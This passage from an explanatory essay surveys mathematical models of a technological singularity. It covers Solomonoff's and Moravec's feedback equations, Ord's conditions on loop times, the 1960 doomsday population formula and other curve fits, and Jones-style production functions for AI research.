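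dc/dt = Rx and d(log x)/dt = 0.173c

Spending adds AI researchers to the community, and the community makes computing cheaper. The constant 0.173 is set so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years. Together the equations give dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R. Because the right-hand side eventually grows as the square of c, c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive level of spending.

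He put that time at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Solving his equation gives slightly shorter times of about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold delays infinity by about 17 years but does not prevent it.

Solomonoff did not believe that growth would become infinite. He wrote that such results usually indicate that the equations break down as the date approaches, and for R = 0.1 he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in 11 years. He identified the continuing fall in the cost of computing as the critical assumption. Engineers had kept the cost falling by moving from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, but he admitted that confidence in undiscovered technologies was a matter of faith. In his equation, a given amount of research also always produces the same percentage improvement,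 which leaves out the diminishing returns that Thorstad stresses.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec modelled the same loop through knowledge. He assumed that each added unit of the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computing power, V, by the same factor, so that V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the work and knowledge grows in proportion to their power, both quantities reach infinity at a finite date. They also do so in the version he thought most realistic, where people keep working at a steady pace while computers add a growing share.

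That version gives very little warning, because the curve looks exponential for almost all of its history. If people working alone would double computing power every two years, Moravec's combined curve is less than 1% above that trend 14 years before it reaches infinity, about 5% above it nine years before, and 55% above it three years before.

Moravec thought V = e^W too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. But he found that weaker assumptions could, surprisingly, still lead to infinity. V = W gives only exponential growth, but V = W² gives a singularity. He got the square from two modest assumptions, that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge.

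The programmer Hal Finney disputed the other half of the loop in a message that the economist Hanson (1999) quoted in *Re: Hans Moravec*. Finney had presented similar equations himself, but doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, along with losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Solomonoff, however, had argued in an afterthought to his paper that a machine n times larger might do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could have full access to one another, whereas human scientists share ideas through the narrow channel of language.

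If Finney is right, the result depends on how strong the diminishing returns are. Suppose the growth rate of knowledge (W) is proportional only to the square root of computing power (V). If V = W², the square root cancels the square and knowledge grows exponentially. If V = e^W, knowledge still reaches infinity in finite time.

In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil preferred growth proportional to A log A. Sandberg reports that he used the internet as an example. The network's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of its size, so its total value to n users is proportional to n log n. Kurzweil found it hard to justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds. He also thought a finite world could not produce infinite knowledge.

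The argument about networks is a reason to prefer A log A, though it depends on a guess about what a larger network is worth to each user. The finite-world argument doesn't support that choice, because a double exponential, or even an ordinary exponential, also eventually outgrows any finite world. Sandberg finds the same mistake among economists who accept only models in which knowledge never becomes infinite and was never zero at a finite date in the past. Only p = 1 meets both conditions. In the worked example, the p = 0.8 curve is at zero 7.14 years before the starting date, and the p = 1.2 curve reaches infinity 7.14 years after it. But Sandberg argues that a model can describe a few decades well without holding for all time.

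Sandberg also questions an earlier model of Kurzweil's, which produces double exponential growth because it assumes that the resources devoted to computing grow exponentially on their own. The acceleration comes from outside the feedback loop, so it is not self-sustaining. Sandberg asks why resources would not also grow with knowledge. If they grew in proportion to it, the growth exponent would be 2 and the model would again reach infinity in finite time.

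Ord considers A log A plausible when the two factors have different causes, for example when A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number. But he says that only a narrow range of equations lies between exponential and singular growth, and expects that slightly harder ideas or slightly more duplicated work could push growth out of that range. Judging by these equations alone, super-exponential growth that never runs to infinity would be unusual.

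### How long one trip round the loop takes

All the equations so far assume that an improvement speeds up research as soon as it is made. But a laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before the system can help develop its successor, and a faster chip has to be manufactured. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the *generation time*, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

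This delay can remove an infinity. For example, if dA/dt = A², with A = 1 at the start and time in years, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. But if each year's gain, A², arrives only at the end of the year, A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and 3,263,442 after five. A grows extremely fast but is finite at every date, because only finitely many finite gains have arrived by then. The same holds for any function f, however steep, as long as the loop always takes the same time.

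Singular growth therefore needs loops that keep getting shorter. Ord's theorem specifies how much shorter. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the lengths of successive loops, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on for the gains they bring. Growth is singular if and only if

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
- the sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

Ord calls the requirement on the loop times the "Zeno condition", after Zeno's paradoxes about infinitely many steps in a finite time. He calls the requirement on the gains the "boundlessness condition".

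The proof has three cases. If the loop times add up to infinity, only finitely many loops fit before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot make A infinite. If the gains add up to a finite number, A has an upper bound however many loops there are. If the loop times add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many loops finish by a fixed date, and A passes every finite level before that date.

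Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord describes a system whose nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. The gains are enormous, but the loop times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … have no finite total, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. In a contrasting case, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The loop times add up to about 100.6 years and the total gain has no limit, so the growth is singular. This system gains only about 100 units in the first 64 years, but it passes every finite level before year 101.

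In Walsh's example, each improvement is half the size of the last, so the system fails the boundlessness condition. Its intelligence would never more than double, even if it completed infinitely many improvements in an afternoon.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which also depends on how much each loop adds. A one-second loop that doubles A and a two-second loop that quadruples it have the same doubling time. In the example with yearly loops and gains of A², the average doubling time is 12 months in the first year, then about 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months. The last few figures nearly halve from year to year, much like the series in Ord's retelling of Solomonoff. But each loop still takes a year, so A stays finite at any date. A forecaster who had only the doubling times could easily make the mistake of predicting a date when A becomes infinite.

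Once loops take time, Ord considers super-exponential growth without an infinity to be the default. It no longer requires an equation in the narrow range around A log A. It happens whenever the percentage gain per loop keeps rising without limit, but the time per loop cannot shrink towards zero fast enough to produce an infinity.

### Solomonoff's series with a shortest possible loop

Ord's version of Solomonoff's series satisfies both conditions, but by the fortieth doubling a loop would last about a tenth of a millisecond. The AI researchers would have to design, build and start using a new generation of computers in that time. Ord thinks it very unlikely that any loop of this kind can become arbitrarily short.

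Suppose no loop can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, so the total gain is 64-fold at month 47.5. Computing speed then doubles every month. The gain is still finite at month 48, when it originally became infinite. A year after the sixth doubling, it is about 262,000-fold.

Removing the infinity makes little difference to some forecasts. Adding the minimum loop length increases the time needed for a thousandfold efficiency gain from just under 48 months to 51.5 months. If the minimum is six months, though, the same gain takes seven years. The length of the shortest loop therefore matters more to a forecast of when AI will reach that gain than whether the idealised equation is singular.

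The feedback loops differ greatly in length. According to Ord, designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, improving how a laboratory trains a model takes months, and improving the software that surrounds a finished model can take seconds. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system. A model could rewrite its surrounding software thousands of times in a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. AI systems may also find ways to speed up training, but he expects training times to reach a minimum.

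If the loop time has a fixed minimum, the shape of later growth depends on how much each loop adds to A. A eventually grows linearly if each loop adds the same amount, and exponentially if each loop adds the same percentage, which Ord considers quite plausible.

### Ceilings, and the phases before them

A shortest loop limits the speed of growth, but there may also be a limit on the level A can reach. A standard way to include one is to subtract a term that is negligible at first:

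dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

This is logistic growth, which starts as an exponential, then slows and levels off at K. The percentage growth rate is k(1 − A/K), so at A = 10 it is about 1% below its starting level if the ceiling is 1,000, and almost unchanged if the ceiling is a million. Early data would hardly distinguish the two ceilings. The same kind of correction makes faster equations level off too. An exponent below 1 does not produce a plateau by itself. With p = 0.8, the percentage growth rate falls, but A keeps rising without limit.

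Growth could hit a ceiling for several reasons. Intelligence may have a limit, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts and could not predict every chaotic system. Energy and materials are also limited. Sandberg points out that an expanding civilisation cannot travel faster than light, so the volume of space it can reach grows at most as the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential growth in resource use. He also cites a physical limit on information storage, which is about 10^43 bits for an object with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre. If such an object stored a quadrillion bits and doubled its storage every year, it would reach that limit in about 93 years.

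Growth would reach other limits sooner. Ord notes that the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far below what some other kind of AI could do with the same computing power. AI systems may also lack training data for some skills, particularly those that people find hard to put into words. Growth might also stop before reaching any of these limits, for example because a system becomes too complex to improve further. An intelligence explosion could therefore end well short of perfect reasoning, and different explosions could end at different levels.

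Ord combines the shortest loop with a ceiling to describe a likely course in phases, which he numbers from 0 to 3:

- In phase 0, people do all the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and the loop gets shorter. The percentage growth rate climbs, so this is the only super-exponential phase.
- In phase 2, the loop is as short as it can get. Capability still grows exponentially, but much faster than in phase 0.
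- In phase 3, growth slows as capability approaches its ceiling, and the curve flattens into a plateau.

The Solomonoff series with a one-month minimum shows how brief some of these phases could be. If the ceiling is a millionfold gain, phase 1 lasts nearly four years and phase 2 a little over a year at most. A singular equation could fit phase 1 very well, because the first five doublings are the same with or without the minimum. The equation would reach infinity at month 48, close to the start of phase 2. In this example, nothing becomes infinite, but the date is still useful as a warning that the pattern of growth is about to change.

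Ord's phases depend on the loop reaching its minimum length before capability nears its ceiling. If the ceiling came first, phase 2 might never happen. His sequence also assumes that each loop brings roughly the same percentage gain, which would be false if improvements became much harder to find.

### Measurements over a finite range

A forecaster could try to tell whether an infinity is coming by measuring the elasticity of f, the percentage by which the rate of progress rises when capability rises by 1%. If growth follows a power of A, the elasticity equals p, so a value above 1 would imply an infinity.

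Ord warns that the test for infinity cannot show whether growth runs to infinity unless the forecaster already knows the form of the equation. The test adds up the time spent at every level from the present one upwards, and data cover only a small part of that range. Faster growth at higher levels can make up for slow growth at low levels, and the reverse is just as possible.

Suppose one AI system grows with p = 1.2 until it reaches A = 1,000, after about 5.3 years with the same k as before, and then continues at p = 1. Extrapolating from the measurements up to that point would predict a singularity, but the system then doubles every three months indefinitely and never reaches infinity. Another system grows with p = 0.8 up to A = 1,000, which takes about 21 years, and then p rises to 1.2. Extrapolating from its early measurements would rule out an infinity, but it reaches one around year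 50. Both forecasts would be wrong even if the measurements were perfectly accurate.

Real measurements of AI capability are also rough. When an estimate lies close to the border between exponential and singular growth, its error can easily be larger than its distance from that border.

Ord still treats an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for singular growth, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also consider whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and how quickly and how far developers can shorten the loop. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their current generation times. Evidence about the loop can rule out singular growth whatever the measured elasticity, because growth through a loop cannot be singular if every improvement has to pass through a step that takes at least a day, such as manufacturing a chip.

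## Fitting curves to history, and how such fits fail

The record of AI research is short, so many forecasters use longer ones, such as world population, economic output and the dates of great inventions. They choose a series and a type of curve with a few adjustable constants, then set the constants to bring the curve as close as possible to the data. If the extended curve reaches infinity, they read off the date when it does.

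If a population grows at a rate proportional to its own square, a growth exponent of 2, its reciprocal falls in a straight line and the population becomes infinite when that line reaches zero. Two population figures are enough to estimate the date. The world had 2 billion people in 1927 and 3 billion in 1960, so the reciprocal, counting in billions, fell from 1/2 to 1/3, a drop of 1/6 in 33 years. At the same pace, the remaining 1/3 takes another 66 years, and the population becomes infinite in 2026.

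### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, reached the same year from two thousand years of data. They worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, discarding any that seemed to be copied from another source, and fitted the curve

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

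where N is the number of people and t is the year. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. The authors gave the date of infinity a margin of 5.5 years either way and put Friday, 13 November 2026 in their title. It was also von Foerster's birthday.

Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, because the animals compete for food and space. But people can communicate and form coalitions, so von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that a larger human population would be better at overcoming natural hazards and would therefore grow at a higher percentage rate. They concluded that technology would keep feeding everyone and that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Their paper argued for cutting the birth rate by about half. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not expect an infinite population.

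The formula gives a population of 2.8 billion for 1960, when the actual figure was 3 billion. It gives 26.6 billion for 2020, when the actual figure was just under 8 billion. It gives about 205 billion for the start of 2026, while the United Nations estimate for that year, cited in *Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026), is about 8.3 billion.

However, the forecast did well for a surprisingly long time. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who writes that hyperbolic growth consistently outperformed conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s. The last column of the table below repeats the two-figure calculation for each successive pair of population figures.

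| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Date of infinity from this figure and the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 2 | 1.9 | |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | 2026 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.5 | 2016 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 2039 |
| 2022 | 8 | 37 | 2080 |

If population had stayed on one hyperbola, each new pair would have given the same date. Instead, the date first moved ten years closer, because population was growing even faster than the formula predicted, and then moved decades further away.

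Annual population growth peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the demographer Dean Spears explains that the population had boomed because sanitation, better nutrition and an understanding of germs helped more children survive. Parents had not started having many more children. Death rates can fall only so far, and families tend to have fewer children once most of them survive. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level.

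The formula had no term for any of this. It linked growth to the size of the population, although much of the recent acceleration came from a fall in mortality that could happen only once. Two thousand years of data could not separate the two explanations, because population and survival had both been rising.

### Population, inventors and world output

The hyperbola remained in use as a description of the past because economists found a better mechanism to explain it. Michael Kremer's 1993 model, which Sandberg summarises, makes two assumptions. Technology limits how many people can live, so any improvement soon produces more people and leaves output per person at subsistence level. More people also means more inventors, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population. Together, these assumptions imply that population grows at a percentage rate proportional to its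 size, which again gives a growth exponent of 2 and an infinite population at a finite date.

Kremer used population estimates going back a million years and found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size for most of history. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another, such as those isolated by rising seas after the last ice age. Those that started with larger populations had faster technological change and population growth. He had only a handful of societies to compare, but the comparison is better evidence than another well-fitting curve because it directly tests the link between population and invention.

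Kremer's model also helps to explain the failure in the twentieth century. Once richer parents had fewer children, better technology no longer produced proportionately more people, and the loop broke. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could restore it, because money could then buy researchers without waiting for anyone to be born. This possibility is a reason to take the mechanism seriously, but not to keep the old date, because the speed of the new loop would not depend on how fast people reproduce.

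Quite different curves can be fitted to world economic output. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson got a good fit to estimates of output over the last two million years using three periods of exponential growth, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. According to Sandberg, a hyperbola fitted the data less well. In Hanson's account, growth stays roughly constant within a period and then jumps to a rate about a hundred times higher, in less time than the old economy took to double.

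Hanson suggested that another jump could come this century if each period contains about the same number of doublings. The two earlier jumps shortened the doubling time by factors of about 246 and 144. A third jump of similar size would make the world economy double every nine to sixteen days. This would satisfy most definitions of a singularity, although nothing in the forecast becomes infinite. The forecast rests on two past jumps, which is very little evidence for a regular pattern.

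Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001) fitted population, output and financial data with a curve that reaches infinity at a date T, with oscillations that get faster as T approaches. Some physical systems show the same pattern before a material breaks. They estimated T as 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as an abrupt change of regime, since they did not believe anything would really become infinite. The oscillations add constants to the curve and make the forecast harder to refute than von Foerster's, because a slowdown may be the end of the acceleration or just a temporary dip.

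David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) dealt with uncertainty more openly by adding random shocks to an equation for super-exponential growth. Roodman fitted the equation to estimates of world output back to 10,000 BCE. Each run of the model gives a different history, so the forecast is a range of dates. Output became infinite in almost every run, with a median date of 2047. Roodman pointed out that this conflicted with the laws of physics and with two centuries of steady growth in income per person in the leading economies. He took the result mainly as a sign that the human economy is unstable.

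These studies used much the same history, but their fitted curves reach infinity in 2026, 2047 or 2052, or not at all. Estimates of output from before modern statistics are rough and often depend on estimates of population, so they are little help in deciding which curve is right.

### Choosing the milestones

Kurzweil's best-known charts use events instead of quantities. They plot the time between successive milestones, from the origin of life to the computer, against how long ago each one happened. The gaps shrink steadily towards the present, and Kurzweil concluded that the rate of fundamental change is doubling every decade.

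Kurzweil was reusing a list that Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, had compiled from several sources. Modis assumed that a milestone soon followed by another had added more complexity to the world than one followed by a long gap. On that assumption, he found that an S-curve fitted the growth of complexity best, with the present about halfway along it. Kurzweil saw an extremely rapid acceleration in the same events. Modis objected to Kurzweil's method and disputed the independence of the data, because lists that copy one another's choice of events count as one piece of evidence.

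Another problem with any list of this kind is that people remember recent events in more detail. Suppose a historian lists one great event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. If each later gap is also a tenth of the one before, the series converges on the day the historian made the list. A historian in 1500 who remembered the past in the same way would have found a singularity in 1500.

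The list of events can also be very short. Sandberg describes an equation by Gerald Hawkins for the years of "mindsteps", or fundamental changes in human thinking, in which each gap is a quarter of the one before. The equation is based on five data points and converges on 2053. It predicted the next mindstep for late 2021. People could disagree about whether the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a near hit, because there is no rule for deciding what a mindstep is. Sandberg adds that believers in a particular kind of singularity are likely to choose both the events and the curve that suit them, perhaps without noticing.

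### S-curves, singly and in a pile

Individual technologies often follow S-curves, because engineers eventually run out of ways to improve them. Kurzweil accepts this, but expects a new technology to take over each time an old one is exhausted, so that overall progress keeps accelerating. An S-curve for one technology is therefore compatible with both his forecast and Modis's, which differ on what comes after it.

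Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied this idea to AI itself. Their main series is the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They modelled it as the sum of three S-curves, one for each wave of AI research:

| Wave | Year of fastest growth | Systems the wave eventually adds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
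| Third | 2024 | 1,665 |

They expect the third wave, based on deep learning, to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough, and conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. A single S-curve fitted to the number of AI papers also grew fastest around 2024. They used the number of transistors on graphics chips and the number of internet users as rough measures of computing power and training data, and in their fits both level off after 2035.

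None of these series measures what AI systems can do. A system that automates a whole profession adds one to the count, and so does one that plays a board game slightly better. If laboratories put their effort into a few general systems instead of many narrow ones, the count can slow while capability accelerates. Events since 2023 support this. According to the fitted curve, the third wave had passed its point of fastest growth by mid-2024, yet the METR time horizon of leading systems kept doubling every few months, and AI systems began doing part of Anthropic's AI research with little supervision. Jin and colleagues may be right about the number of systems and papers, but that would reveal little about a singularity.

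Their fits to the total number of AI systems also barely distinguish a curve that levels off from one that runs to infinity. They compared models using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit, penalises extra constants and is better when lower. The three S-curves scored 168.55, while the oscillating curve of Johansen and Sornette, which runs to infinity, scored 168.88. The S-curves did have a much smaller average percentage error, 3% against 15%, and they did clearly better on systems from universities alone. A plain exponential scored 443.68, so the data are good evidence against steady exponential growth in the number of AI systems.

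The estimated year of fastest growth is doubtful too. In separate fits for systems from universities, from companies and from collaborations between them, growth was fastest in 2017, 2022 and 2021 respectively. The total can't keep accelerating until 2024 if growth in all its parts began to slow by 2022. Some systems may fall outside the three categories, but otherwise the fits contradict one another by more than a year. The total's turning point also lies beyond the last data point, so the estimated size of the third wave depends heavily on the assumption that growth is S-shaped.

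Most important, the modellers choose how many waves to fit. In their fit, the second wave was about four times the size of the first, and the third about 26 times the size of the second. An S-curve for the current wave does not show whether a fourth will begin or how large it would be. Jin and colleagues expect new breakthroughs in the long run, but their conclusion that no singularity is near depends on none coming soon, and the curves provide no evidence for that.

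### Nordhaus's tests, and a loop that has not started

The economist William Nordhaus asked what the economy should look like if a singularity were approaching, rather than extending a curve to a date. His *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) treats a singularity as a sharp acceleration of economic growth driven by computing. The central question is how easily computers and information can replace ordinary inputs such as labour. If they can do so easily, productivity growth should be speeding up and a growing share of income should be going to owners of capital.

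Kendiukhov (2020) reports in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* that the tests on the whole suggested a singularity was not near. Nordhaus reached the same conclusion in the version he published in 2021. Both versions predate the current generation of AI, so they are no guide to today's economy. The method is still useful because anyone can repeat it with new figures, and because it tests for changes in the mechanism that a smooth curve through old data would miss.

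Even so, economic figures may not give much warning. In Kendiukhov's model, people do all the work of improving AI until it is as capable as they are, and then AI takes over that work. His example starts with AI at one hundredth of the human level and doubles it every 18 months, as computer performance has tended to do. AI reaches the human level after about ten years. From then on its growth rate is proportional to the square of its level, and it becomes infinite about two years later.

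A curve fitted to the first ten years would be a perfect exponential with no singularity. The model is only an illustration, and Kendiukhov thinks the acceleration would probably begin earlier in practice, as AI takes over part of the work or as people and machines work well together. But the model shows why Sandberg doubts that historical series can support or refute an intelligence explosion. A curve fitted to the past describes whatever drove growth then, so if AI research becomes a new driver, the evidence has to come from AI research.

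### Checks for any fitted date

Apart from asking whether the series measures the thing being forecast, a reader can test a fitted date in several ways.

- **Hide the latest data and fit the curve again.** Von Foerster and colleagues tried something like this. They calculated that Charlemagne, using only the population evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This was real evidence that the hyperbola described the past, but it could not detect a change that had not yet begun.

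- **Start from a different period.** Birchenall notes that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, would have expected the world to reach its present population by the year 1000.

- **Try another curve.** Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* offers an interactive version of the doomsday formula, in which a date near 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 also give a reasonable fit by eye. The published margin of 5.5 years covered only the scatter of the data around one type of curve. It did not cover the chance that the type was wrong, which was by far the larger source of error.

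- **Plot the growth rate as well as the total.** The doomsday formula required population to grow by about 1.6% a year in 1963, by 2.3% in 1984 and by 14% in 2020. The actual rate was above the formula's in 1963 and then began to fall. But the total had built up a lead, and it did not drop behind the formula until about 1993. Someone who watched only the total would have noticed the break some thirty years late.

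- **Find the shortest possible loop.** The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recalls an objection from demographers that the population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The formula's doubling time is about half of the time left before infinity, so it passed below nine months in the spring of 2025. This was enough to rule out the infinity as soon as the paper appeared, although it gave no hint that growth would turn down in the 1960s.

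- **Run the curve backwards.** The doomsday formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of the age of the universe. The forecaster needs a reason to think that the predicted date falls inside the range where the curve works.

- **Treat forecasts of decline in the same way.** Birchenall makes this point with a joke, extending Japan's present population loss of 0.77% a year to the whole world until nobody is left. He also applies his warning to AI, as Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione* reports: progress can be real and fast today without being bound to keep accelerating.

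## Modelling AI research as a production process with bottlenecks

Forecasters can model AI research itself instead of fitting a curve to past growth. They then derive the growth exponent from two factors, how much extra researchers help and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky described both factors in words.

### Bostrom's ratio and Yudkowsky's returns

Bostrom, a philosopher, wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, whether from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so the same effort brings less progress when recalcitrance is high.

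Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which most of the effort to improve the system comes from the system itself. From then on, optimisation power rises with intelligence. If the two rise in proportion and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

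Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level, for example because a project was missing only one key insight, or because plenty of spare hardware was already available for a better program to use. He offered these as possibilities and did not measure them. The ratio is close to a definition, since recalcitrance is whatever makes the two sides equal. A forecast therefore depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

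Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) frames the same question in terms of returns on investment, as how much more thinking a mind gets back when it uses its thinking to improve itself. His main evidence is human evolution. Human brains are only three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and evolution did not take longer and longer to produce each further gain in ability. He inferred that returns had not diminished sharply over that range. He also argued that the history of science is a poor guide, because scientists' brains stayed the same while their problems got harder. That is a good reason to doubt simple extrapolation from that history, but the evolution of a single lineage is weak evidence about machines, and Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

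### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation in 1995 that makes these ideas exact:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In the equation, A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the pace. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI by treating A as algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable system. By one simple measure, based on the computing power needed to match the early language model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

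The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. It is usually below 1 because teams repeat one another's work. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. At λ = 0.6, they make only about 52% more.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives a percentage growth rate of δL^λ/A^β. This has the same form as Bostrom's ratio, with effort in the numerator and difficulty in the denominator. If β is positive and the number of researchers stays fixed, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises.

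*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results in farming, medicine, computer chips and the American economy as a whole. It found that research productivity was falling almost everywhere. Keeping up with Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The growth in the number of chip researchers seems to support Thorstad's argument about diminishing returns. But chip density doubled about 21 times while that number grew, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If λ is 1, that gives a β of about 0.2. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates β at about 3 for the whole economy, which means that each doubling of productivity multiplies the research effort needed to keep growth steady by eight. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but at very different rates.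 Part of the difference arises because β depends on what A measures.

### Letting the software do the research

Suppose AI systems can do all of the research, and let C be the computing power available to run them. When A doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so in suitable units L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

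The growth exponent is therefore p = 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 when λ is greater than β, that is, when the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. The table compares two values of β, with λ fixed at 0.6.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour needed to keep the percentage growth rate steady when A doubles | 1.6 times as much | 2.5 times as much |
| Research labour available when A doubles | 2 times as much | 2 times as much |
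| Change in the percentage growth rate | up 15% | down 13% |
| Growth exponent, p | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Returns ratio, r | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Ideas get harder to find in both columns, but the research workforce grows fast enough to make up for it only in the left-hand column.

A fixed amount of computing power (C) affects the pace of growth but not the exponent. If C instead grows by a steady percentage, efficiency (A) settles into exponential growth even at p = 0.8 rather than fizzling out, and it doubles three times for every doubling of computing power. A software feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can therefore still multiply the effect of new chips.

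The step L = CA treats better software as a larger number of equally able researchers. Tadepalli objects that many weak researchers are not equivalent to an outstanding one, and so distinguishes two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

### People and machines in the same laboratory

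AI takes over research gradually. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, define research labour as the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies that the available chips can run, counting each copy as equal to one human researcher. When A rises by 1%, the number of copies rises by 1%, but total labour rises by less because the number of people stays the same. The growth exponent at any moment is 1 − β + λs, where s is the share of labour that AI provides.

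With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 again, 1,000 people and 500 AI copies, machines provide a third of the labour, so the exponent is 0.8 and percentage growth is slowing. After A has doubled twice, there are 2,000 copies, the machine share is two thirds and the exponent reaches 1. The percentage growth rate has fallen by 13% by this point. It then starts to rise, but returns to its initial level only when A is about 20 times its starting value. A forecaster who measured only the early decline would conclude that the loop was dying out.

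Simple addition works if people and machines can do the same jobs. If each does tasks that the other cannot, a better model may multiply their contributions instead:

L = H^(1−s) × (CA)^s

Here H is the number of people and s is the share of tasks that AI performs. The exponent is again 1 − β + λs, but s no longer rises with the number of copies. If AI performs half the tasks, the exponent stays at 0.9 however many copies run. Growth accelerates by itself only if AI comes to perform more than two thirds of the tasks. Hybrid research could therefore speed up either through cheaper copies or through AI taking over more kinds of work, depending on how easily AI and human researchers can substitute for each other.

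Kendiukhov's 2020 model assumes that AI replaces human engineers all at once. AI's level grows exponentially while humans do the engineering, and once AI takes over, its growth rate is proportional to the square of its level.

The date at which the model reaches infinity is not very sensitive to how far AI has to go. With a doubling every 18 months, misjudging the starting gap by a factor of ten moves the date by about five years, and a factor of 100,000 moves it by about 25. The date is very sensitive to the form of the equation. In Jones's terms, Kendiukhov's squared growth means λ = 1 and β = 0, so research effort is never duplicated and ideas don't get harder to find. If β were 1, the model would have no singularity.

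Kendiukhov allows that the acceleration could begin before AI reaches human level, because people and machines together may outperform either alone, as they did for a time in chess. This advantage may not last, since chess programs are now so strong that a human partner probably adds little.

### When computing power holds research back

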